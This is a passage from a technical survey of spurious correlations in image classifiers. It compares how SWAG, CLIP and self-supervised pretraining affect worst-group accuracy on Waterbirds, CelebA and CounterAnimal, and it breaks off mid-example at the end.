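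To separate the explanations, one could fine-tune the same SWAG network on 224-pixel images from three versions of ImageNet-1k: the full set, one without the bird classes, and one without an equal number of other animal classes. The gain on Waterbirds should shrink mainly when the birds are missing if bird labels are responsible, but the gain should remain in all three versions if object labels in general are responsible. Repeating the fine-tuning on the full set at 384 and 518 pixels would show how much image size adds.

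### Better features or a better head?

Mehta and colleagues don't report a balanced readout, so their results can't show whether SWAG's features contain more information about birds or only lead to a better-weighted head.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide the missing readout for fully fine-tuned networks. They compared several pretrained versions of ViT-B on Waterbirds, using validation WGA to choose the settings, and then applied DFR. The table gives WGA.

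| Pretraining | Original head | Balanced readout |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 51.2% | 80.4% |
| ImageNet-21k | 69.9% | 87.2% |
| SWAG | 82.7% | 87.5% |

SWAG leads ImageNet-21k by 12.8 points with the original head but by only 0.3 points with a balanced head, or about two images in a group of 642. So although SWAG has some 250 times as many images, its features after fine-tuning are barely better. The extra images mainly made the original head rely less on the background. Compared with ImageNet-1k, SWAG's features are better by 7.1 points with a balanced head, but the gain with the original head is 31.5 points.

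SWAG therefore helps a lot when group labels are unavailable and the head has to be trained on biased data. With a few hundred group-balanced images, ImageNet-21k pretraining works about as well, at least on this benchmark. The same study's ResNet-50, pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, reached 90.2% with a balanced readout, higher than any of the three transformers in the table.

Yang and colleagues took their pretrained weights from public repositories, so the training recipes differ along with the data. They also report no variation between runs for these results. Fine-tuning may have evened out differences in the frozen features. A balanced readout on Mehta's frozen networks would show how much of the 10- to 16-point advantage over ImageNet-1k comes from better information about birds.

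NICO++, a second benchmark in the study, has 60 object classes photographed in six contexts, such as grass or water. Some combinations of class and context never appear in training. Original-head WGA for ViT-B was 20% with ImageNet-1k, 48% with ImageNet-21k and 50% with SWAG. Each test group has about 50 images, so the difference between ImageNet-21k and SWAG is a single image. The improvement over ImageNet-1k with either larger collection is much clearer than any advantage of hashtags over hand-made labels.

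### Instagram pictures without the tags

The effect of the hashtags is hard to separate from that of the images. SEER, a self-supervised method, trains on Instagram images and ignores their hashtags. Li and colleagues tested a RegNetY 32GF pretrained with SEER on a billion uncurated images and then fully fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Its accuracy dropped by 7.1 points when backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 6.4 for the same architecture trained only on ImageNet, so the pretraining did not reduce its reliance on backgrounds. It did reduce reliance on the watermark, which raised carton accuracy by 18 points, compared with 32 without the pretraining.

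SWAG reduced reliance on backgrounds after fine-tuning, but this result was for transformers, so comparing it with SEER doesn't isolate the effect of the hashtags. Google's JFT-300M, which has 300 million images with automatically generated labels, would be another useful test, but the dataset is private, which makes controlled comparisons difficult for outsiders.

### Number of images or variety?

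SWAG has about 2,800 times as many images as ImageNet-1k and 27 times as many labels, so its results can't show whether the number of images or the variety of labels matters more. The number of images mattered most in Ramanujan and colleagues' wildlife camera experiments, but these measured effective robustness instead of WGA.

Ramanujan and colleagues also varied the diversity within each label. They grouped ImageNet classes under 16 broad labels and drew the images for each label from 4, 8 or 12 of its subclasses, keeping the total number of images fixed. Robustness was the same in all three cases. It was also the same whether 150,000 pretraining images came from ImageNet or from iNaturalist, although iNaturalist's plants and animals are closer to the task.

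The kind of picture did matter for synthetic images. Pretraining on computer-generated fractals gave much less robustness than pretraining on the same number of photographs, and even ten times as many fractals did not close the gap. Images from Stable Diffusion, which generates realistic pictures from text, worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images but slightly worse at a million. Variety may therefore matter only up to a point, which ordinary photo collections have already passed. The team notes that the result can't hold for a dataset that repeats one image.

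It is an open question whether this carries over to worst groups, but Mahajan and colleagues trained a set of networks that is almost right for testing it. They varied the number of Instagram pictures from 3.5 million to 3.5 billion and used either 1,500 or 17,000 hashtags, while keeping the architectures the same. Their largest networks recognized both birds and scenes better after training on the larger set of tags, which suggests that label variety can improve core and spurious features together. Fitting a balanced readout on Waterbirds for each network would separate the effect of the number of pictures from that of the variety of tags. SWAG improved the readout only slightly over ImageNet-21k, so the gains from more pictures may level off well before a billion.

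## Pretraining on images with captions: CLIP and its relatives

Captions let a network learn names beyond a fixed list of hashtags, even one with 27,000 entries. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million images and captions from the web, and users can turn it into a classifier by typing the names of the classes. The head of such a classifier is not fitted to the task's images, so its errors on minority groups have a different origin from those of the networks discussed so far.

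### What the caption loss rewards

CLIP has an image encoder, which is the backbone, and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector of length one. In a batch of N image–caption pairs, let sᵢₖ be the inner product of image i's vector and caption k's vector. The loss, which Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, also use for fine-tuning, is

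−(1/2N) · Σᵢ [log(exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)) + log(exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖᵢ/τ))],

where τ is a scale that the network learns. The first term is small when image i lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second is small when caption i lies closer to its own image than to the other images.

Any feature that helps tell one caption from another can lower this loss, including features of the background. If a caption reads "a gull on the beach" and no other caption in the batch mentions a beach, the network can find the right match from sand and waves alone, and recognizing the gull lowers the loss very little. If another caption reads "a dog on the beach", the network must also recognize the animal. Training includes both kinds of batch, so it favors features that encode both the bird and the scene, without marking either as the property that defines a label.

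The text encoder learns from the same pairs. If most pictures with "duck" in the caption show water, moving the vector for "duck" toward the vectors for pictures of water lowers the loss. The word's vector can then carry a spurious correlation from the web into any classifier that uses it.

### A head made from text

In *zero-shot classification*, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, write these vectors as the columns of a weight matrix that multiplies the image's features. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the sign of

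(t₁ − t₂)·z,

where t₁ and t₂ are the text vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird" and z is the image vector. The difference t₁ − t₂ is therefore a head like any other, with weights that come from captions instead of from balanced or biased task data, and with no constant term.

A made-up example shows how such a head can fail even when the features are good. Suppose the backbone outputs two perfectly accurate numbers. The first is the core feature, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. The text-derived head has weights (0.4, 0.6), and a head fitted on balanced data has weights (1, 0). A positive score means "waterbird".

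| Group | Features | Text-derived head | Balanced head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (+1, +1) | +1.0 | +1 |
| Waterbird on land | (+1, −1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | +1 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −1.0 | −1 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, +1) | −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2 | −1 |

The text-derived head gets both minority groups wrong, while the balanced head gets every group right from the same features. A better backbone would not fix the text-derived head. If the two features were noisy, some waterbirds on land would score above zero by chance, and removing the noise would make the text-derived head wrong more often.

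*Spurious Feature Eraser* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar failure in CLIP itself. When classifying images as spiders or crabs, CLIP recognized only about 42% of the spiders shown against a beach background. Cutting away the background raised accuracy to 90%. Evidently, CLIP's features were sufficient to identify a spider, but the beach had more influence on the classification.

### Three heads on the same backbone

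Several teams have tried different heads on CLIP's features. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) compares standard training, which it describes as updating only CLIP's last projection layer, with DFR that uses true group labels. Yang, Nushi and colleagues also froze both encoders and trained only the projection layers. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, trained a linear head on frozen features. The latter two teams used group DRO instead of DFR for their results with group labels. The table shows WGA on Waterbirds.

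| Source | Backbone | Zero-shot | Trained on biased data | Trained with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 7.9% | – |
| Yang, Nushi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 44.9% | 54.4% | 73.7% |
| You and colleagues | ResNet-50 | – | 45.6% | 73.2% |
| Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 65.9% | – |
| Yang, Nushi and colleagues | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 34.0% | 58.1% | 90.8% |
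| You and colleagues | Vision transformer | – | 57.9% | 89.7% |
| Setlur and colleagues | Large vision transformer | 59.4% | 70.7% | 93.2% |

The second table shows WGA on CelebA.

| Source | Backbone | Zero-shot | Trained on biased data | Trained with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 11.9% | – |
| You and colleagues | ResNet-50 | – | 52.8% | 82.2% |
| Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 62.1% | 28.3% | – |
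| You and colleagues | Vision transformer | – | 23.3% | 85.6% |
| Setlur and colleagues | Large vision transformer | 77.7% | 54.8% | 90.8% |

In You's comparison, the balanced readout raises the transformer's worst-group accuracy by 32 points on Waterbirds and 62 on CelebA. Most of CLIP's failure on minority groups therefore comes from the head, as it did for fine-tuned ImageNet networks.

The bad weighting has a different source in each dataset. On CelebA, the zero-shot head beats the head trained on biased data in every comparison, often by a wide margin. Yang, Nushi and colleagues left CelebA out of their experiments because CLIP's zero-shot accuracy did not drop for blond men. CLIP seems to have learned little connection between hair color and gender from captions, and the shortcut appears only when a head is trained on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the zero-shot head already does badly, and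 a head trained on biased data usually does better. The exception is Zhang and Ré's ResNet-50, which falls from 36.6% to 7.9%.

Setlur and colleagues describe their CelebA task as predicting gender, with hair color as the spurious feature, but their numbers better fit the usual task of predicting hair color, with gender as the spurious feature. In their results table, the row for Zhang and Ré's method exactly matches Zhang and Ré's own hair-color results. The large transformer also predicts what they call the spurious feature with 99% accuracy, which is plausible for gender but not for hair color. Zhang and Ré's introduction gives the CLIP ResNet-50 a WGA of 6.0% on CelebA, but their tables show that this result is for Living-17, a dataset of animal classes with several subclasses each.

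### Birds and hair in CLIP's features

The frozen CLIP ResNet-50 has a balanced-readout WGA of 73.2% on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues found 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA for the frozen ImageNet-1k ResNet-50. This fits the earlier explanation based on pretraining labels, because captions, unlike ImageNet labels, can mention hair color. The teams fitted their readouts differently, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

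The 73.2% also underestimates how much information about birds the CLIP ResNet-50's features contain. Zhang and Ré trained an *adapter*, a two-layer network with about 1% as many weights as the backbone, on the same frozen features. Their training loss pulls images that the zero-shot head gets wrong toward images of the same class that it gets right. The adapter reached 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. Training used no group labels, but Zhang and Ré did use them on validation data to choose settings. The adapter can combine features nonlinearly, so some of the 10.5-point gain on Waterbirds may come from information that a linear head can't use.

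Zhang and Ré also report a WGA of only 51.9% to 65.9% for "DFR" with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. They assumed that group labels were unavailable, so they balanced the images that the zero-shot head classified correctly against those it misclassified, rather than balancing the groups themselves. Many of the errors come from outside the minority groups, so the resulting set is only partly balanced and the scores understate the quality of the features.

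The training loss also seems to matter when the encoders stay frozen. Yang, Nushi and colleagues trained the projection layers on Waterbirds with CLIP's own loss, using prompts that contain the class names as captions. WGA was 77.1% for the ResNet-50 and 89.7% for the transformer, compared with 54.4% and 58.1% for ordinary classification training on the same images. CLIP's loss did nearly as well as group DRO on the transformer and better on the ResNet-50. They stopped each run at its best validation WGA, so the method still needs some group labels.

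### Why published zero-shot scores disagree

Reported zero-shot worst-group accuracy (WGA) for CLIP's ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds ranges from 25.7% (Zhang and Ré) to 83.6% (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, 2025). Prompts alone can cause differences this large, because they serve as the classification head in zero-shot classification. The table below shows how they affect the accuracy of each group. Its first two rows come from Yang, Nushi and colleagues, and the third comes from *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022).

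| Backbone | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.6% | 59.0% | 93.4% | 44.9% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 55.6% | 34.0% | 99.3% | 90.2% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |

The ViT-L/14 in the second row is less sensitive to the background than the ResNet-50, although its WGA is lower (34.0% against 44.9%). Changing the background lowers its accuracy by 22 points for waterbirds and 9 for landbirds, compared with 33 and 49 for the ResNet-50. Its main error is classifying too many birds as landbirds, whatever the background. A zero-shot head has no data to correct this threshold error.

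A rough calculation separates the two problems. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution and all groups have the same spread, the four accuracies determine how far each group's average score lies from the threshold. Moving the threshold to make the worst two groups equally accurate would raise the transformer's WGA from 34% to about 67%, but the ResNet-50's only from 45% to about 52%. Zero-shot WGA is therefore a poor measure of background reliance unless the report also gives the accuracy of each group.

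Prompts that mention the spurious feature have mixed effects. With prompts such as "a waterbird on a land background", Zhang and Ré raised the ResNet-50's WGA from 36.6% to 55.9% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 74.0% to 70.8% on CelebA. When Setlur and colleagues added an instruction to ignore the spurious feature, WGA rose by 2 points on Waterbirds and by 9 points on CelebA, from 77.7% to 86.7%. They concluded that the instruction had no substantial effect, but this is true only of Waterbirds.

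### Larger networks read the background better

Setlur and colleagues tested whether larger CLIP networks and larger pretraining sets solve the problem. They measured the gap between average accuracy and WGA for zero-shot prediction of the label and of the spurious feature. At larger scale, the gap for the spurious feature shrank, while the gap for the label stayed the same or grew. On Waterbirds, the large transformer in the tables above had a WGA of 90.6% when predicting the background and 59.4% when predicting the bird.

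Zhang and Ré's results for OpenAI's networks show no benefit from size either. Zero-shot WGA on Waterbirds fell as the transformers became more powerful, from 47.0% for ViT-B/32 to 34.0% for ViT-B/16 and 25.7% for ViT-L/14.

The features did improve with scale. When Setlur and colleagues trained a linear head on the frozen features with group DRO, average accuracy and WGA rose with model and data size. So a larger network encodes the bird better, but its text-derived head doesn't use that information any better.

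Because the network predicts backgrounds well, their method uses its predictions to assign approximate group labels to the training images, and then trains a linear head on those groups with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA, within three points of group DRO with true group labels. The user needs labeled training images and has to know what the spurious feature is, but doesn't have to label the groups by hand.

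Setlur and colleagues also offer a theory of why scale doesn't fix the text-derived head. In their model, each image has a core number r, which is the label y = ±1 plus noise of variance σ², and a background number c = ±1 that usually agrees with y. Each caption names either the label or the background. They solve a simplified contrastive loss exactly for linear encoders, with unlimited data. The best text encoder gives "waterbird" and "water" the same vector, since the two captions go with almost the same pictures. The score that separates the classes is then proportional to

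sin θ · r/√(σ² + 1) + cos θ · c,

where θ is at most of order 1/σ². When the core feature is noisy, θ is small and the background dominates. The zero-shot classifier then does worse than random guessing on minority groups, and more data can't help because the optimal solution is itself wrong.

The theory predicts the right direction but too large an effect. If the text vectors for the bird and the background were identical, the two zero-shot classifiers would always agree, so in minority images the network would get the bird wrong whenever it got the background right. Since it recognizes the background in over 90% of the images in each group, it would label fewer than 10% of minority birds correctly. Its actual worst-group accuracy is 59.4%, so CLIP's text encoder separates the two concepts considerably.

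### CounterAnimal

Waterbirds is an imperfect test for CLIP because its pictures are collages and few people write "landbird" in a caption. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a test made from natural photographs. They argue that most robustness tests were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks, so CLIP may look robust only because it learned different shortcuts.

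CounterAnimal contains photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes from iNaturalist. For each class, a "common" group shows the animal against a usual background, such as polar bears on snow, and a "counter" group shows it against a plausible but less usual one, such as polar bears on dirt. The drop in accuracy from the common group to the counter group is meant to measure reliance on the background. Rubinstein and colleagues measured a drop of 15.0 points for CLIP's ViT-L/14. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports error rates for ViT-B/16 that imply a drop from 67.9% to 53.4%.

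Wang and colleagues found that changing the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP networks with various backbones and pretraining sets, but had little effect on ImageNet networks. They also argue theoretically that the CLIP loss offers no extra robustness to spurious features. Larger networks and better pretraining data reduced the problem.

The comparison with ImageNet networks has two weaknesses. First, according to Agarwal and colleagues, the division into an easy and a hard group was based on CLIP's accuracy. Pictures selected because CLIP fails on them will tend to be harder for CLIP than for a network trained differently, even if the failures have nothing to do with backgrounds. Wang raised the reverse objection to the older tests. Second, the comparison changes the head as well as the backbone, since CLIP classifies through text and the ImageNet networks use a head trained on labeled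 images of the same 45 species. Training a head on frozen CLIP features, using images with balanced backgrounds, would show how much of the difference lies in the features.

The benefit of size on CounterAnimal seems to conflict with Setlur's results, but the two tests differ. In CounterAnimal, a network that is better at telling similar species apart may gain most in the harder group, which would shrink the drop even if the network used backgrounds just as much.

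### How much of the drop is due to the background?

Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds by using a segmentation network to cut each picture into objects, then placing one object on gray, cropping around it and enlarging it to full size. This reduced the drop for ViT-L/14 from 15.0 to 8.5 points, which suggests that backgrounds caused only part of it. They chose the object for which CLIP gave the highest probability to the true label, which a user wouldn't know. Choosing the object without using the label gave nearly the same drop, 8.8 points.

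They conclude that the counter group is simply harder, by roughly 8 to 10 points, and that backgrounds may not be the main cause of the drop. Backgrounds could still play a large role, since the procedure removed over 40% of the drop. However, some of that reduction may be due to size, because cropping also makes small animals larger.

Their second experiment supports the conclusion less well. It used AlphaCLIP, a modified CLIP that also takes a mask of the object as input, and the drop shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. But AlphaCLIP still receives the full background, with the mask as a hint about where to focus, so the remaining 15.2 points can include background effects.

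Agarwal and colleagues classified the errors. They clustered an image's patches by their features, blocked the network's access to one cluster at a time, and recorded how much the image-text similarity fell. This gave them a map of the regions that supported each prediction. They called an error background-driven if its map overlapped mainly with the background. They also used GPT-4o to judge whether the predicted and true species look alike.

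Only 6.2% of ViT-B/16's errors in CounterAnimal's easy group and 7.3% in the hard group were background-driven. About 60% of all its errors on the dataset were confusions between similar species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Multiplying the background-driven shares by each group's error rate gives background-driven errors on 2.0% of the easy images and 3.4% of the hard ones. By this count, backgrounds explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy from the easy group to the hard group. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that differences in viewpoint, size and pose account for much of the rest.

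This count is probably too low. When a network gives jaguar and cheetah similar scores, grass in the background may decide the prediction even though the map lies mostly on the animal, and the method would count the error as a confusion between species. The team's own dataset, COVAR, provides evidence of such cases. It was made by taking 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and using a generative image editor to place each object in 20 backgrounds. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, to 52%, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Yet the method attributed only 15.6% of the errors on the edited pictures to the background, or about 7.5 errors per 100 images. Either the backgrounds caused many errors that the method missed, or the editing made the objects themselves harder to recognize.

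Judging by the two replies, backgrounds account for between a tenth and a half of the CounterAnimal drop. CLIP does rely on backgrounds, but less than the full drop would suggest.

### Newer caption-trained networks

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 networks on COVAR, including recent ones trained on larger or more carefully filtered caption sets. DataComp-1B and DFN-5B are filtered collections of web images and captions. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are Google networks trained with a loss calculated for each image–caption pair separately, without comparing it to the rest of the batch. The table shows results for the pictures with edited backgrounds. Its last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors classified as background-driven using the maps.

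| Network | Pretraining data | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Such errors per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8 |
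| ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | WebLI | 64.9% | 20.3% | 7.1 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3 |

Accuracy has improved since the OpenAI networks, but background-driven errors have not fallen nearly as much. Among networks pretrained on LAION-2B, ViT-bigG/14 is 2 points more accurate than the much smaller ViT-L/14 but makes the same number of these errors. The SigLIP 2 network that takes 512-pixel images is among the most accurate tested, yet it makes about as many background-driven errors as the oldest networks.

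The team says curated data such as DataComp-1B reduces background reliance, but their results support this only weakly. With ViT-L/14, the share of errors driven by background is slightly smaller for DataComp-1B than for OpenAI's data. With ViT-B/32, it is much larger, at 23.6% for DataComp-1B and 14.0% for OpenAI's data, though the DataComp-1B version also used slightly larger images, so the comparison isn't exact.

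Object size had a much stronger effect. Shrinking the objects raised the background-driven share to between 28% and 51% across the 18 networks, so a small bird in a wide landscape is a harder test for a caption-trained network than the same bird in close-up.

### Ambiguous words and text in images

A text-derived head can also fail in ways that no trained head would. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, broke down CLIP's image features into thousands of components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of the directions correspond to something recognizable, such as clip art or a red tint. They estimated how much component j contributes to the match y between an image and a prompt as

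Rⱼ ≈ aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the component's strength in that image. They then looked for pictures that matched a class name strongly without belonging to the class, because of a component that contributed far more than it does in real examples.

This turned up over 220 failures of four kinds. Some class names have two meanings, such as "crane". Others are compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", and a picture related to only one of the words can score highly. In other cases, the picture contained written text or showed something that often accompanies the object.

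Dreyer and colleagues compared text-derived heads with linear heads trained on the same image features. The text-derived heads were better at rejecting pictures with a spurious cue but much worse with ambiguous words and written text. Larger CLIP networks did better overall. More detailed prompts also helped, especially against written text, but a simple template such as "an image of" helped less with ambiguous words.

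The choice of test pictures affects this comparison. The team found most of the failures by searching for mistakes made by the text-derived head, which puts that head at a disadvantage. But the spurious cues include 50 artifacts already known from ImageNet, which a head trained on ImageNet is especially likely to have learned.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranks the images of each class by how strongly they show the class's usual spurious cues and measures how well accuracy holds up on images where the cues are weak. Replacing CLIP's text-derived head with a linear head trained on ImageNet significantly reduced its effective robustness. This supports the text-derived head's advantage on spurious cues, as do the CelebA results, but most teams found that head to be worse on Waterbirds. Which head is safer seems to depend on whether the captions or the task's training data contain the stronger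 spurious correlation.

The class names may be another reason for CLIP's low zero-shot scores on Waterbirds. "Waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the backgrounds, so their text vectors may lie unusually close to the vectors for pictures of water and land. One could test this by replacing the two prompts with the names of the 200 species and sorting the predicted species into the two classes. If the class names lower the scores, WGA should rise without any change to the image features.

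Biased data can lead a head trained on CLIP features to rely on spurious cues. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear head to detect melanoma on features from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Two of the most influential components responded to red or pink tints, which the head treated as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The team then trained a second head on the same backbone, adding random amounts of the red direction to the features so that red no longer predicted the label. With this head, adding red to the images lowered melanoma accuracy by only 5 points.

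It would be simpler to delete the spurious direction from the features altogether. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, tested this on frozen CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 networks with several datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and CounterAnimal. If v is a direction of length one that represents the unwanted concept, the edited features are

z − (v·z)v.

Some linear methods detected the concepts as well as nonlinear ones, which suggests that a linear readout misses little of this information. Deleting a concept's direction worked less well. Even the linear method that separated concepts best reduced accuracy on some images that didn't contain the concept. The directions for the spurious and core features evidently overlap, so deleting one can damage the other, whereas fitting a head on balanced data can find a compromise between them.

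## Self-supervised pretraining and the suppression of core features

Labels, hashtags and captions reflect what people chose to name in a picture. Self-supervised pretraining uses only the images, so a network learns about the bird only if that helps it complete its training task. If the background is enough for the task, the features may contain little about birds, leaving little for a balanced readout to recover.

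### What each objective lets a network discard

Most self-supervised methods rely on *augmentation*, meaning random changes to an image such as cropping, flipping and shifting the colors. Each augmented version is called a *view* of the image. There are four common training objectives.

- *Contrastive learning*, as in SimCLR and MoCo. The network has to match two views of one photograph and keep them apart from views of other photographs. The loss has the same form as CLIP's, with a second view in place of the caption. The network can discard whatever augmentation changes, and also whatever it doesn't need for telling the photographs apart.
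- *Self-distillation*, as in SimSiam, BYOL and DINO. The network sees one view and predicts the output that a second copy of the network gives for another view. There are no other photographs to compare with. The network can discard anything the two views don't share.
- *Redundancy reduction*, as in Barlow Twins. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation, over a batch, between feature i of one view and feature j of the other. The loss is Σᵢ(1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ², where λ is a constant. Each feature has to agree between views without duplicating another feature. This discourages a network from encoding the same thing twice, but many uncorrelated features could still all describe the background.
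- *Masked reconstruction*, as in masked autoencoders. The network sees part of an image and fills in the missing patches. Older autoencoders compress the whole image and rebuild it. The network can discard details that hardly affect the pixel error, which may include a small bird.

Cropping favors the background in the first three objectives because two random crops of a Waterbirds image will nearly always both contain some background, but one may miss the bird.

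### How an easy feature satisfies the loss

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, rewrote the contrastive loss as the sum of two terms. Up to a constant factor, it is

−(1/n) · Σᵢⱼ s(zᵢ, zⱼ) + (τ/n) · Σᵢ log Σₖ exp(s(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ),

where s is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, i and j are views of the same photograph, k runs over all the other views in the batch, n is the batch size, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The first term is small when the views of a photograph have similar features. The second is small when the features of the whole batch are spread out.

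Any property that stays the same between views of a photograph but varies between photographs can lower both terms of the contrastive loss. If one such property is easy to detect, the network may encode it and leave out others that would lower the loss equally well, which is called *feature suppression*. For example, two crops of a photograph usually have similar colors, so SimCLR learns much less about objects without color augmentation.

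Chen and colleagues controlled the strength of the easy feature by adding channels containing a random binary code to each image. Augmentation left the code unchanged, so both views of an image had the same code. Just a few bits ruined a linear readout of MNIST digits, and the damage was just as severe on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A rough calculation shows why just a few bits can have a large effect. Ten bits give 1,024 possible codes, so in a batch of 1,024 images, only about one other image shares a given image's code. A network can therefore almost solve the matching task using the code alone, without using the image content. Each additional bit halves the number of other images that share the code, so the batch size would have to double to keep that number the same.

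Other contrastive losses had the same problem, and so did BYOL in a preliminary test. The problem was much smaller for a variational autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct the image.

The codes were random and unrelated to the labels, so feature suppression doesn't require a spurious correlation. It can happen in perfectly balanced data if the unwanted feature is easy to detect and survives augmentation.

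Size can also make a feature dominant. The team placed two MNIST digits on a canvas, kept one 20 pixels wide and enlarged the other. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images and then fitted a linear head to recognize only the small digit. The table shows the head's accuracy.

| Training | Other digit 20 pixels wide | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
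| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| None (random weights) | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

Once the other digit was three times as wide, the SimCLR network trained with the higher temperature retained little more about the small digit than an untrained network did. SimCLR still reached at least 96% after training on images with 16 digits of equal size, so crowding was not the cause. Supervised training did well throughout, presumably because its labels covered digits of both sizes.

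A Waterbirds image resembles the unequal pair, with the background corresponding to the large digit. The experiment provides less evidence about photographs in which the object fills most of the frame.

In a third experiment, the team laid copies of an MNIST digit over each ImageNet photograph. As the number of distinct digits in the training set rose, SimCLR's features became better for recognizing digits and much worse for recognizing the ImageNet classes. The accuracy of supervised networks on the ImageNet classes hardly changed.

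### Why more training may not help

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that a network can fully minimize the contrastive loss and still suppress a feature. They describe each image by several independent features, each distributed uniformly over a sphere, and let the number of comparison images go to infinity. For any feature, some encoder that ignores it completely reaches the minimum loss, and so does some encoder that separates all its values.

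Suppose an encoder outputs only the color of an image. Both views of an image then get the same output, and the outputs are spread evenly over the sphere, so neither term of the loss can be any lower. An encoder that outputs only the shape achieves the same loss.

Some other factor must then determine which feature the network learns. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) points to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions.

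Robinson and colleagues found signs of this in Trifeature, a dataset of images that vary in color, shape and texture. They trained 33 SimCLR networks with different settings. Networks with a lower loss were better at predicting color but worse at predicting shape and texture. A low pretraining loss therefore does not guarantee that the core feature is present.

At a high temperature, the networks encoded color well and the other two features poorly, and at a low temperature the reverse. A low temperature gives more weight to the images that are hardest to tell apart. For a network that relies on color, these are images of similar color, so it has to use other features. But Robinson and colleagues also proved that every encoder that minimizes the loss ignores any feature shared by all the images in a comparison, so making the task harder can replace one suppressed feature with another.

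They proposed *implicit feature modification* to avoid this trade-off. If v is the feature vector of an image, v⁺ that of its other view and vᵢ⁻ those of other images, the method makes the changes

v⁺ → v⁺ − εv and vᵢ⁻ → vᵢ⁻ + εv,

where ε is a small constant. This makes the matching pair look less alike and the other pairs more alike, in exactly the direction the network is using. Training then minimizes the average of the ordinary loss and the loss after these changes. On Trifeature, the method improved the readout of all three features at every temperature tested. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes it raised accuracy only from 80.4% to 81.1%, so the benefit on ordinary photographs may be small.

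Adding a reconstruction loss is another possible remedy, since a network can't rebuild an image from color alone. According to *Learning the Unlearned* (2024), this takes too much computation for training at CLIP's scale. Robinson and colleagues mention earlier work in which combining contrastive learning with an autoencoder preserved some features but weakened others.

### Four groups in an augmentation graph

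In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply these ideas to spurious correlations. They treat every augmented picture as a point in a graph. The strength of the link between two points is the probability that augmentation produces both from the same original photograph. Pictures from different groups can be linked because augmentation can obscure the differences between them. For example, a crop that shows only water could come from a picture of a waterbird or a landbird.

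Take the four Waterbirds groups, all of equal size, and some invented numbers. Suppose the links from a picture divide as follows:

- 0.70 to its own group
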